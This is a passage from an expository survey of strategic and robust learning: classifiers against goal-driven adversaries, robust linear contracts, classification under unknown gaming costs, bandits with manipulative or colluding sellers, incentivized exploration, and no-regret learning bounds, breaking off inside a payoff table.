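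The experiment used real ratings of 300 coats by 290 people, but simulated how users would react to the classifier. Each simulated user adjusted their profile so that the classifier would be right about coats they already knew. With 24 known coats per user, the new method was 6.4% more accurate than a standard one, and 12 were enough for most of that gain. The gain was smaller when users judged the classifier's mistakes by a different formula from the one the system assumed. A system whose incentives align with its users' therefore has a reason to publish how it works, whereas a lender might prefer to keep its rule secret.

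## Planning for opponents with goals instead of the worst case

Guarding against attackers who gain from any mistake can make a classifier less accurate. In *Adversaries with Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) argue that designers should use what they know about an opponent's goals. For example, an online seller wants a product to look more expensive, not cheaper. Someone who tampers with road signs gains more if a car reads "stop" as "yield" than if it confuses two signs about turning.

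### Two training objectives

Suppose a classifier f has to label an image x whose true class is y. An opponent can add a small change δ from a set of allowed changes Δ, for instance by shifting each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps out of 255. The standard defence, adversarial training, minimises the errors that remain under the most harmful change:

minimise over f: E[ max over δ in Δ of loss(y, f(x + δ)) ].

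The training algorithm searches for a harmful change to each training image, adjusts the model to label the altered image correctly, and repeats.

Strategic training gives the opponent a utility u(y, ŷ), the amount it gains when the classifier labels an image of class y as ŷ. The opponent chooses the change δᵤ that maximises u(y, f(x + δ)). The designer collects the plausible utilities in an "incentive uncertainty set" U and trains against the worst of them:

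minimise over f: max over u in U of E[ loss(y, f(x + δᵤ)) ].

With ten classes, a utility is a table of 100 numbers, which Ehrenberg and colleagues scale to between 0 and 1. If U contains every such table, one of them gives 1 for each wrong label and 0 for each right one. An opponent with that table causes an error whenever it can, so no other opponent in U does more damage. The second objective then equals the first, which makes adversarial training the special case with the widest possible set of goals. If the only opponent in U has nothing to gain, the objective reduces to ordinary training. Removing a utility from U either reduces the lowest achievable error or leaves it unchanged.

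### What knowing the goals is worth

Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. With ordinary training, a common neural network had 93.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under worst-case attack. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 79.8% but raised accuracy under attack to 45.5%.

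The adversarially trained model was much more accurate against opponents with narrower goals. Its accuracy averaged 69.9% against opponents who wanted one particular wrong label for each class, such as "truck" for every dog, and 58.5% against opponents who would accept any of three wrong labels per class. Accuracy also ranged from 59.8% to 77.3% among the single-target opponents, so the number of targets wasn't the only thing that mattered.

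The researchers then trained models against single-target opponents whose goals the designer knew. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a random sample of such opponents in the middle column:

| Training | Unaltered images | Single-target opponent | Worst-case attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategic, goals known | 90.6 | 76.6 | 30.2 |
| Adversarial | 79.8 | 68.6 | 45.5 |

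Knowing the opponent's goals added 8 points against the expected opponent and recovered most of the accuracy on unaltered images. If the opponent instead wanted to cause any error, the same model did 15.3 points worse than the adversarially trained one.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, strategic training raised accuracy against known opponents by far more, from 50.5% to 76.4%. The strategically trained model was only 53.9% accurate on unaltered images, so the attacks made it more accurate. A likely reason is that the simulated opponent knows each image's true class and alters the image towards a target set for that class. A model trained on these altered images can learn to recognise the changes and infer the class from them. That part of the gain would disappear if the opponent picked new targets.

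A designer rarely knows an opponent's exact targets, but may know what kind of opponent to expect. One who fears detection may prefer subtle swaps within a category, such as a dog for a cat, while one who wants to cause chaos may prefer to swap a dog for a truck. Swaps within a category are harder to defend against. Training against all opponents who stay within categories raised accuracy against the worst of them from 49.6% to 52.5%. The equivalent training for opponents who cross categories raised it from 67.4% to 73.4%. On a set of German road signs, the gains were 9.5 points for swaps within categories and 6.1 points for swaps across them.

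To hedge against a wrong guess, the designer can mix randomly chosen goals with the guessed ones during training. When the guess was right, strategic training still beat adversarial training if it used random goals 80% of the time. When the guess was wrong and the opponent had the most damaging single-target goals, adversarial training did better however much the designer hedged. A wrong guess did less harm when it had the wrong targets but the right type of goal. Against the worst opponent of the easiest type, which mostly wanted swaps across categories, a model trained with random goals about 70% of the time did slightly better than an adversarially trained one. A designer therefore risks less by relying on the type of goal than on the exact goal.

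Adversarial training also relies on assumptions. It protects only against changes up to a chosen size, and some methods for trial-and-error learners similarly assume that manipulators have a limited budget.

### Paying an agent whose options are unknown

In these experiments, the designer knows what the opponent can do but may not know what it wants. Employers often have the reverse problem, because they know that a worker wants money but can't list everything the worker might do to earn it. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) shows that an employer can handle this uncertainty by paying the worker a fixed share of the output.

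Suppose the designer knows that an agent can produce output worth 100 on average, at an effort cost of 25. The agent may have other options that the designer can't foresee. The designer sees only the output, can't pay less than zero, and offers a share α of whatever the agent produces.

1. The known option gives the agent 100α − 25, so the agent will choose another option only if it gives at least that much.
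2. Effort never has a negative cost, so the average payment to the agent is at least 100α − 25 too.
3. For each unit the agent receives, the designer keeps (1 − α)/α units. The designer's average profit is therefore at least ((1 − α)/α) × (100α − 25), whatever the agent does.

| Agent's share | Agent's payoff from the known option | Designer's profit if the agent uses it | Designer's guaranteed profit |
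|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| 40% | 15 | 60 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 35 | 40 | 23.3 |
| 80% | 55 | 20 | 13.8 |

With average output Y and cost c, the guarantee is (1 − α)Y − ((1 − α)/α)c. Its slope in α is −Y + c/α², which is zero at α = √(c/Y). At this share, the guarantee is (√Y − √c)². Here the best share is √(25/100) = ½, and the guaranteed profit is (10 − 5)² = 25.

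The designer could end up with little more than this amount. Suppose the agent has an unforeseen way to produce slightly more than 50 with no effort. The agent prefers it because half of that is slightly more than 25, and the designer gets the other half.

A designer who was certain that the agent's only alternative was to do nothing could offer a 25% share and earn 75. But that share leaves the agent with nothing after the cost of effort, so the agent would prefer any effortless option that produced even 1 unit. Offering 50% instead gives up 25 units of profit if the known option is the best one, but provides a guarantee if the agent has a better option.

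Other contracts can be much easier to exploit. Suppose the known option always produces at least 60, and the designer offers a bonus of 50 for reaching 60. This costs as much as a half share if the agent works as expected. But if the agent finds an effortless way to produce exactly 60, it can earn the full bonus without effort, and the designer keeps only 10. Under the half share, the designer would keep 30 from the same output.

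Carroll proves that no single contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one. In outline, the proof starts with a graph of payment against output for any contract. An unforeseen option can mix outputs in any proportions, so it can reach any weighted average of points on the graph. These averages fill a region, and the worst one for the designer that still pays the agent enough lies on the region's edge. A straight line that touches the region at that point never pays less than the original contract. Under this linear contract, the agent is at least as well off as before, and the designer's guarantee is at least as high. The line may include a fixed payment, which the designer can drop without changing the agent's choice.

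The result depends on the rule that payments can't be negative. If the agent could pay the designer, the designer could sell the agent the whole project for a guaranteed 75. The result also requires the possible unforeseen options to be varied enough, but allowing for one extra option of any kind is sufficient. The model doesn't suit jobs in which the agent could gain a lot privately from harming the designer, such as by stealing the output.

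It also assumes that the designer picks a single contract. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proves that choosing at random between linear contracts gives a strictly better guarantee whenever the best single contract pays the agent a positive share. This works only if the designer accepts a guarantee that holds on average over the random draw.

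Linear pay also protects against other kinds of ignorance. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) shows that a linear contract has the best worst case when the designer knows each option's cost and average output, but not how the output varies. The guarantee can still be far below what a fully informed designer would earn, and *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that the worst-case shortfall grows in proportion to the number of options. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, extends the result to agents who divide their effort among several tasks. For teams, Zuo proves that unless every member's pay is linear in the results, the only equilibrium that survives this uncertainty is one in which nobody makes an effort.

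The same idea applies to forecasters. Proper scoring rules reward experts for reporting what they believe, but researchers have paid less attention to whether experts have enough reason to gather more information. *Robust Incentives for Effort* (Carroll, 2013) suggests giving an expert a share of the profit from the decision based on the report. The contract with the best guarantee is a variation that bases the expert's pay on a restricted list of decisions.

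### When the cost of gaming is uncertain

A college can't offer rejected applicants a share of its success, so it has to predict how much applicants will spend to get in. In the earlier admissions example, applicants would spend up to 1 on points that cost 0.05 each. They could therefore add up to 20 points, so a cutoff of 80 admitted exactly those with true scores of 60 or more.

Suppose the office wrongly believes that a point costs 0.04. It then expects applicants to buy up to 25 points, so it sets the cutoff at 85. Qualified applicants with true scores between 60 and 65 can't reach it, so 5% of decisions are wrong. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) point out in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* that overestimating people's ability to game isn't safe. Some qualified people need to change their features to correct a wrong rejection, and a rule that expects too much gaming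 shuts them out.

The errors are larger when the cost of gaming is low, because the distance people can move is inversely proportional to the cost. If a point costs 0.02 and the office assumes 0.01, its estimate is again off by 0.01, but it expects people to gain 100 points when they can gain only 50.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that if a designer misjudges the relative costs of changing different features, even slightly, then for some population a rule that makes no mistakes under the assumed costs may do no better than a coin flip under the true ones. That population is a worst case, so they also studied a more ordinary one, in which the scores of qualified and unqualified people follow two bell curves of equal width. If the averages are four standard deviations apart, the best rule is wrong 2.3% of the time. If the designer overestimates by two standard deviations how far people can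 move their scores, the rule rejects half of the qualified people and the error rises to 25%.

A designer who can release several rules can learn the costs from people's reactions. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld consider cases where this is impossible or unethical, such as financial regulation or testing in schools. Their designer specifies a range of plausible costs and chooses the rule with the lowest worst-case error across that range. If the admissions office knows only that applicants can buy between 20 and 25 points, it should set the cutoff at 82.5, and at most 2.5% of its decisions will be wrong. If the range is 10 to 30 points, the best cutoff is 80, but up to 10% may be wrong. A wider range is more likely to include the true costs but gives a weaker guarantee.

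When there are many features, their algorithm also penalises the rule for relying on those that are easy to change. After T steps, it comes within about 1/√T of the best possible value of the training objective, apart from sampling error. Training against a range of possibilities also did better in Levanon and Rosenfeld's earlier simulation, where the learner misjudged how hard features were to change.

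### Costs that depend on the rule

The designer's own choices can change the cost of gaming. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the Covid-19 pandemic, demand for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, study a college that knows this year's admission rule will affect next year's costs, but not exactly how. The college chooses the rule that minimises total errors over the two years, assuming that next year's costs will be the worst that rule might cause. It can choose a new rule once it sees those costs.

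They simulated 10,000 applicants using real distributions of SAT scores and extracurricular activities, then compared this rule with one that ignored its effect on future costs. The table gives averages per 100 applicants:

| | Rule that considers future costs | Rule that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, first year | 26.8 | 25.9 |
| Wrong decisions, second year | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| Qualified applicants who game, first year | 23.5 | 9.1 |
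| Unqualified applicants who game, first year | 13.4 | 24.6 |
| All applicants who game, second year | 2.5 | 18.3 |

The first rule did slightly worse in the first year but made far fewer mistakes over the two years (34.2 compared with 49.7), largely because it made gaming more expensive for the second year's applicants. It also led more than twice as many qualified applicants to game in the first year, so the college gained partly by making them worse off.

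The researchers chose the formulas that link the rule to later costs and used the same formulas to simulate those costs. The experiment therefore shows what a college could gain from understanding its influence, but not what it would lose by misjudging that influence. Their fast method is also approximate. In a separate test, it took 12 seconds, while finding the optimum took almost five hours, but its total loss was on average 24.5% above the optimum.

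### Rules that work whatever people believe

A designer may also misjudge what agents believe about one another. Economic models often treat these beliefs as common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. The economist Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that game theory would become realistic only if theorists repeatedly weakened such assumptions. *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) describes a research programme that states these assumptions explicitly and then relaxes them.

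In some auctions, a bidder's best bid depends on what they believe about their rivals. Suppose a bidder values an item at 8 in an auction where the winner pays their own bid. If the bidder thinks the only rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and that the rival bids half of it, the best bid is 4. If the bidder thinks the range is 0 to 4 instead, the best bid is 2. A seller who wants to predict the bids therefore has to know what bidders believe about each other. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best bid is 8 in both cases.

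In the standard model, the two auctions bring in the same revenue on average. Hanming Fang and Stephen Morris found that this no longer holds if each bidder also gets a rough signal of the rival's value. Without further assumptions, it isn't possible to say which earns more.

Bergemann and Morris, in *Robust mechanism design* (2005), asked what a designer must do to get the intended result whatever the agents believe. In many settings, the mechanism has to be ex post incentive-compatible, which means that telling the truth would still be a best response if an agent learned everyone else's information, provided the others are truthful. This is necessary, for example, when the designer wants one specific outcome for each combination of agents' information, but it may not be when payments among the agents have to add up to zero. If each agent's value for an outcome depends only on its own information,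 ex post incentive compatibility is the same as strategyproofness.

A designer who assumes more about participants' beliefs can sometimes get a much better result. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that if bidders' values are correlated and the seller knows exactly how, the seller can design an auction that takes the bidders' entire gain from trade. The auction uses each bidder's beliefs about the others to infer that bidder's own value. Zvika Neeman showed that this fails if two bidders can hold the same beliefs but value the item differently. A second-price auction leaves the bidders part of the gain, but it doesn't depend on their beliefs about each other.

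## Trial and error with self-interested options and users

A platform that recommends restaurants can learn whether one is good only by sending people there. Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the nickname for slot machines. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of K options and sees only that option's reward.

A learner that always picks the option with the best average so far can get stuck. If the better of two restaurants serves a bad meal to its first visitor, its average may stay below the other's forever, because nobody goes back. The learner therefore has to explore, which means sometimes trying options that look worse. Three standard algorithms do this in different ways:

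- UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each option's average and picks the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the learner tries the option more often.
- ε-greedy usually picks the option with the best average, but occasionally picks one at random.
- Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best one.

Regret here is the reward a learner loses by not always picking the option that is best on average. If the options are honest, all three algorithms keep regret to the order of K ln T. This bound grows slowly with T, since ln T only doubles when T rises from 10,000 to 100 million.

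### Sellers who pay to look better

Restaurants want the platform to recommend them, and they can offer discounts or free dishes to earn better reviews. *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) studies sellers who each want the learner to pick them as often as possible. Whenever the learner picks a seller, that seller can alter its own reward, up to a fixed total budget.

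In the paper's simulations, three sellers offer average rewards of 5, 8 and 10, and the learner makes 10,000 choices. Suppose the middle seller adds its whole budget of 100 to its reward the first time the learner picks it. After n picks, this raises its average by 100/n, so it looks at least as good as the best seller for about 50 picks. The learner loses 2 on each pick, or about 100 in total. If the weakest seller does the same, it looks at least as good as the best for about 20 picks, and the learner loses 5 on each, again about 100 in total. In general, a seller whose average is Δ below the best can use a budget of B to get about B/Δ picks. The learner loses Δ on each, so the total loss is about B, regardless of Δ.

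With budgets of 100 each, the two sellers therefore reduce the learner's reward by about 200 out of a possible 100,000. With budgets of 10, they reduce it by about 20, and in the simulations ordinary exploration accounted for most of the regret. But if the middle seller had 20,000 to spend, it could look like the best option for all 10,000 rounds, and the learner would lose a fifth of the possible reward.

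Feng and colleagues prove that for all three algorithms, regret is at most of order max(B, K ln T), where B is now the sellers' total budget. The average loss per round still goes to zero if B grows more slowly than T. No better bound is possible for UCB, even if every seller plays a best response. Under UCB, a seller's dominant strategy is to spend its whole budget at the first opportunity, even though early spending also uses up its exploration bonus while its rivals still have large ones. For the other two algorithms, the same spending pattern causes a loss of the same order, but nobody has shown that it is an equilibrium.

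The result depends on the best option delivering at least its true reward. An attacker who can lower that option's rewards needs a budget of only about ln T to cause regret proportional to T, because the learner soon stops picking an option that looks bad, which leaves few rewards to lower. A self-interested seller has no reason to make itself look worse, and its rivals can't change its rewards, so self-interested agents are much less dangerous here than a worst-case attacker.

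### Sellers who keep part of the reward

Sellers may care about profit as well as how often the learner picks them. In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017), the chosen option receives the reward, decides how much to pass on to the learner, and keeps the rest. A contractor, for instance, can do a job carefully or cut corners.

Suppose one seller produces 1 in each round and another produces 0.8. If they compete, the first passes on slightly more than 0.8 to the learner, which soon picks it almost every time. The first seller keeps about 0.2 a round and the second gets nothing. If both pass on nothing, the learner gets nothing and has no reason to prefer either, so it picks each in about half the rounds. The first seller then earns 0.5 a round on average and the second 0.4, so both earn more than they would by competing.

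Sellers can sustain this without communicating. If they can see what others pass on, each can pass on nothing until the other passes on something, and then pass on everything from then on. A seller that deviates first then has to match a rival that passes on its full reward, so it gains almost nothing. If sellers can see only whom the learner picks, a seller that has been picked less often can pass on a tiny amount until the counts even out. Braverman and colleagues prove that this works against every algorithm with low worst-case regret, and that the learner's total reward then grows more slowly than T.

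A regret guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it compares the learner's reward with that of the best single option, given what the options actually passed to the learner. If they all pass nothing, the best option in hindsight also yields nothing, so the learner has no regret.

With more sellers, each gets a smaller share of the rounds, so the best seller has more to gain from competing. The collusion that Braverman and colleagues construct for K sellers works if the gap between the best and second-best rewards is at most 1/K of the best. If there are ten sellers and the top two have rewards of 1 and 0.85, the best seller would earn 0.1 a round by colluding but almost 0.15 by competing. The theorem also shows only that a bad equilibrium exists, and sellers might settle on a better one.

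The two papers differ because the best seller in Feng and colleagues' model never holds anything back, while the best seller in Braverman and colleagues' model can profit by doing so. Collusion alone doesn't explain the difference, since Feng and colleagues' bound holds even if one person controls all the inferior sellers.

*Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2023) studies sellers who can hold back or make an extra effort, where at least one is honest and never delivers less than its natural quality. UCB and ε-greedy then earn almost as much per round as the best honest seller's average, whatever the others do. Algorithms that test every option for a while and then commit to the one that did best lack this guarantee, because a seller can work hard during the test and slack off afterwards.

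In this model, sellers also can't see whom the platform picks, as on Uber or Amazon Mechanical Turk, so they can't use the market-sharing scheme. If enough sellers can reach the top quality level, and everyone knows what that level is, every equilibrium gives the platform close to top quality. For example, if the top level is 0.9 and the sellers who can reach it deliver 0.6 on average without extra effort, three such sellers are enough.

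In Braverman and colleagues' mechanism, the learner instead starts by asking each seller to report its average reward. It uses a proper scoring rule to give sellers extra rounds at the end for accurate reports. After collecting the reports, it picks the best seller for as long as that seller passes on the second-best average every round, which is 0.8 in the example. As in a second-price auction, the winner's own report doesn't affect how much it must pass on. No mechanism can guarantee the learner more than the second-best average in this setting.

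This mechanism is fragile because a seller that falls short once loses all its remaining rounds. Esmaeili and colleagues show that a similar mechanism can fail even if every seller is honest but sometimes slips. With five equally good sellers and a 1% chance of a slip each round, it would drop all of them after about 500 rounds on average. In their own version, sellers make the same reports, but the platform then runs an algorithm such as UCB, so a seller that slips loses only some of its rounds. The platform drops a seller only if the seller delivers more than it claimed it could. In equilibrium, the platform gets the highest quality that the second-best seller can reach.

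### Users who leave exploring to others

Even with honest sellers, a platform may be unable to explore, because its users decide where to go. Each user wants the option that looks best now and would rather let someone else test the others. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) gives the example of the navigation app Waze, whose president admitted that the app sometimes sends drivers down a road because it has no data on that road. If Waze did this too often, drivers would stop following its advice.

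Suppose restaurant A is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8 to every user, and restaurant B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. The platform learns a restaurant's value after one visit. Users know these odds and their place in the queue, but not what earlier users found. On average, A is worth 6 and B is worth 5, so the first user goes to A.

If the platform tells later users nothing, they all go to A too. If it tells them everything, the second user tries B when A turns out to be worth 4. But when A is worth 8, nobody ever tries B, even though it has a 50% chance of being worth 10.

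The platform can do better by giving only a recommendation. It sends the second user to B whenever A is worth 4, and also one-third of the time when A is worth 8. A user told to try B can work out that A is worth 4 with probability ¾ and 8 with probability ¼, for an average of 5. B's average is also 5, so the user has no reason to refuse.

If the second user didn't try B, the platform sends the third user there. If the second user did try it, the third gets whichever restaurant is better. A third user who is told to try B doesn't know which of these happened. Taking both into account, B is worth 7.5 on average and A only 6.5, so this user follows the advice as well. From then on, the platform knows both values. The table shows what each user gets on average:

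| | First user | Second user | Third user | Later users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform reveals nothing | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Platform reveals everything | 6 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Platform only recommends | 6 | 6 | 6.7 | 8 |

The second and third users do worse than they would with full information, but no worse than if they ignored the platform and went to A.

Kremer and colleagues work out the best policy of this kind when each option can have any value within a range. If the known option, A, is bad, the platform has an early user try the other option, B, because that user gives up the least. If A is better, a later user tries B. The number of users who get a worse option than they could have had stays below a fixed limit, however many users there are. But the policy requires some chance that A is worth less than B's average. If A were worth either 6 or 8, no recommendation could persuade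 anyone to try B.

In practice, one meal doesn't reveal a restaurant's quality. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) allows for random rewards and any fixed number of options. The platform hides one round of exploration among many rounds in which it recommends the option that actually looks best. Users can't tell which kind of round they are in, so following the advice is their best response. As T increases, regret grows at the same rate as for the best algorithms that can force people to explore. The paper also shows how to convert any bandit algorithm into an incentive-compatible one.

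Persuading users adds a constant to the regret. This constant depends on users' initial beliefs and can be arbitrarily large. For some beliefs, persuasion is impossible. If users can infer nothing about the difference between A and B from A's quality, no amount of data on A can make B look better than A.

### The price of strong beliefs

Sellke and Slivkins (2020) prove in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* that Thompson sampling can be incentive-compatible without any changes when the options' qualities are independent. If all options have the same expected quality at the start, it is in users' interest to follow the algorithm's recommendations from the first round. A good result for an option raises its expected quality and the chance that the algorithm recommends it, so a recommendation is evidence that the option is good.

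If the options start with different expected qualities, the platform first needs a certain number of trials of each. It must also decide in advance when to switch to Thompson sampling, because the timing of the switch could otherwise reveal what it has learned. After the switch, incentive compatibility causes no further loss, so the only loss is the delay while the platform collects the first trials.

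Sellke and Slivkins derive a lower limit on that time. The platform has to try option B at least once even if B is worse, and it can recommend B at most T times if B is better. On average, users who are told to try B mustn't lose by it. T must therefore be at least

(expected loss from one trial if B is worse) / (expected gain per round if B is better),

where each expectation counts the other case as zero.

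Suppose each try of an option either succeeds or fails, and users at first consider every success rate equally likely. They then hear only of successes for A and only of failures for B. The formula gives the minimum number of rounds the platform needs to be certain of trying B once:

| What users have heard | Minimum number of rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 success for A, 1 failure for B | 11 |
| 3 successes for A, 3 failures for B | 379 |
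| 8 successes for A, 8 failures for B | about 739,000 |

The time needed grows exponentially with the strength of users' beliefs. When that strength is held fixed, the time grows only polynomially with the number of options for common kinds of belief. Sellke and Slivkins come close to these limits with an algorithm that explores rarely at first. What it learns makes its later recommendations more valuable, so it can explore more often without losing users' trust. The restaurant platform did the same when it explored one-third of the time with the second user and always with the third.

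With two options, the time needed grows exponentially only with the strength of the weaker belief, so a well-known competitor is less of an obstacle than the table might suggest. A platform can persuade people to leave a restaurant they know well, as long as they are still unsure about the new one.

### What users have to believe

These schemes work only if users trust the platform. In the restaurant example, the platform would learn sooner if it sent every second user to B. Users can't check how often it recommends B. If they suspect that it always recommends B to them, they learn nothing about A from the recommendation, so they go to A.

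The platform also has to know what users believe. If the second user thinks B is worth only 4.5 on average, then when A is worth 8, the platform can send them to B at most one-seventh of the time, instead of one-third. A platform that isn't sure what users believe can use the lower figure, which also works for more optimistic users but makes exploration slower. One of Mansour and colleagues' algorithms is cautious in this way and needs only limited knowledge of users' beliefs, which can differ from person to person.

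Information from outside the platform does more harm. If the first user tells the second that A is worth 8, the second will refuse to try B, and so will everyone else who hears about it. Review sites publish this kind of information, although Kremer and colleagues argue that users of the travel site TripAdvisor rely mostly on its rankings. The less users know about their place in the queue, the closer the platform can get to the best possible result, but they also have a reason to find it out.

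Mansour and colleagues suggest medical trials as an application, since organisers already withhold interim results from patients to avoid bias. They call their proposal "highly idealized". It assumes, for instance, that patients update their beliefs correctly and don't mind risk.

### Paying people to explore

Money can replace some of this secrecy. In the restaurant example, a payment of 1 would be enough to get the second user to choose B every time, so the platform would learn both values one user sooner. Kremer and colleagues conclude that a planner with a budget should spend all of it on the second user.

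However, payments can distort the data. Mansour and colleagues warn that paid medical trials may attract poorer patients, and discounts may attract customers who care more about price. Users rewarded for trying something also tend to rate it too highly. Feng and colleagues report that their result has helped other researchers show that standard algorithms can tolerate this upward bias.

A payer may also be unable to see how much the other side gains from each choice. In Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), *When the Agent Learns Too*, an electricity company pays an operator of home batteries to reserve capacity for the grid. The company sees how much capacity the operator reserves but not the operator's profit, and the operator is still learning what is profitable. The company therefore estimates the profits from the operator's choices. If the operator turns down an extra payment of 5 for option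 B and picks A, it probably expects A to be worth at least 5 more than B without the payment. Some choices are misleading because the operator is experimenting, so the company looks for the profit estimates that conflict least with all the choices it has seen.

Dogan and colleagues prove that the company's regret per round goes to zero if the operator's mistakes become rare enough. They assume that the operator doesn't try to work out how the company sets its payments. An operator that did might turn down good offers early to get better ones later.

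*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) extends this approach to choices that also affect future conditions, as when an insurer's discounts change how much risk its customers take. The payer first learns which payments change the agent's behaviour, then uses them to steer it. The combined welfare of payer and agent approaches the best possible level if the agent explores enough and has low regret. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because earlier work cited by Helou shows that if an agent can respond to payments in any way, the payer's regret must grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

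## Learning agents that play against each other

Advertisers, shops and drivers increasingly let algorithms choose for them, and each algorithm's choices change the payoffs from which the others learn. If every agent ends up with little regret, theorists can predict some features of the outcome without knowing which algorithms the agents use. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls low regret a lower bound on rationality, because an agent that always best-responds has no regret, and many simple algorithms can also achieve low regret.

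### What average play looks like

An example from Roughgarden's *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2015) can be described using roads. Every day, four drivers each choose one of six roads, and the delay on a road equals the number of drivers on it. It is a Nash equilibrium for them all to choose different roads, which gives each driver a delay of 1.

Now suppose that on a random half of the days the drivers use only roads 1, 3 and 5, and on the other days only roads 2, 4 and 6. Each day, two drivers picked at random share a road and the other two have a road each, so a driver's average delay is 1.5. A driver who took road 1 every day would have the same average delay. On even-road days no one else would be on road 1, so the delay would be 1. On odd-road days the other three drivers would be on the three odd roads, with an average of one on road 1, so the average delay would be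 2. No driver has any regret, although at least half of the roads are empty every day.

This pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no agent would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action. A correlated equilibrium is stricter, requiring that no agent can gain by changing its action even after it learns which action it is about to take. The drivers' pattern is not a correlated equilibrium, because a driver about to take road 1 can infer that the even roads are empty and cut the delay to 1 by switching to one of them.

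If every agent's regret per round goes to zero, the frequencies of the combinations of actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This follows from the definitions, since regret measures what an agent would have gained from a fixed action. The agents can still cycle through the same combinations forever. Garrido-Merchán warns that people often say no-regret learners reach correlated equilibria, when the usual guarantee covers only coarse correlated equilibria. Such learners also shouldn't be expected to find a Nash equilibrium in general, because no known algorithm can compute one quickly in every game.

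### A cost bound that survives without equilibrium

In games where agents minimize costs, the price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Researchers first calculated it for Nash equilibria, but those results are of little use if agents never reach one. Roughgarden noticed that many of the proofs barely used the assumption of equilibrium.

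Let Cᵢ(s) be agent i's cost when everyone's actions are s, and let C(s) be the total. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any two outcomes s and s*,

Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

Each term on the left is the cost to one agent of switching to its action in s* while everyone else keeps playing s. The inequality limits how badly the others' choices can spoil these switches. If s is a Nash equilibrium and s* is the cheapest outcome, the bound takes three steps:

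1. No agent gains by switching, so Cᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ).
2. Adding this up over all agents and applying smoothness gives C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).
3. If μ is below 1, rearranging gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*).

Suppose the delay on each road equals the number of drivers on it, and a road has z drivers in s and y in s*. Each of the y drivers who might switch to it would face a delay of at most z + 1, so the road adds at most y(z + 1) to the left-hand side. For whole numbers,

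y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z²,

and y² and z² are the road's total delays in the two outcomes. The game is therefore (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, and the bound is (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. The same numbers work for any delay that rises linearly with traffic.

This bound can't be lowered. Suppose there are three drivers and six roads, A1 to A3 and B1 to B3. Driver 1 can take a short route over A1 and B1 or a long one over A2, A3 and B2, and the other drivers' options follow the same pattern in rotation. If all take the short route, each has a delay of 2, for a total of 6. If all take the long one, each A road has two drivers and each B road has one, so each driver's delay is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, for a total of 15. A driver who then switched to the short route would share the A road with two others and the B road with one, for a delay of 3 + 2 = 5, so nobody gains by switching.

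The bound also holds for agents that only learn. In any one round, some agents might have saved something by playing their part of s*, so step 1 fails by the amount of those savings. But each agent's part of s* is a fixed action, and the average amount a no-regret learner could have saved by playing any fixed action is at most an amount that goes to zero. Step 2 works in every round because smoothness holds for every outcome, not just equilibria. The average cost over time is therefore at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum, plus an error that vanishes. If agents' average costs are up to 10% higher than their best fixed actions would have given them, the bound for linear delays rises only from 2.5 to about 2.9.

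A similar argument applies to payoffs. When bidders compete in separate second-price auctions for several items, no-regret bidding achieves at least half of the highest possible total value in the long run. This assumes that an extra item is worth less to a bidder the more items they already have, and that no bidder's bids for a set of items add up to more than the set is worth to them.

*When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) points out that the smoothness bound can be well above the true price of anarchy. If each driver uses just one of several parallel roads with linear delays, a Nash equilibrium without randomisation has a total delay of at most 4/3 of the optimum, but no smoothness proof can show this. Some games aren't smooth at all, such as models where agents build a network together and one agent changing its strategy can disconnect the network, making everyone's cost infinite. The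 bound also covers only the total cost, so one agent can still gain by making another worse off.

### Exploiting a learner

Someone who knows that an opponent runs a no-regret algorithm can plan around it. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, call this player the optimizer. In the following version of their example, the optimizer picks the row, the learner picks the column, and each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first:

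| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
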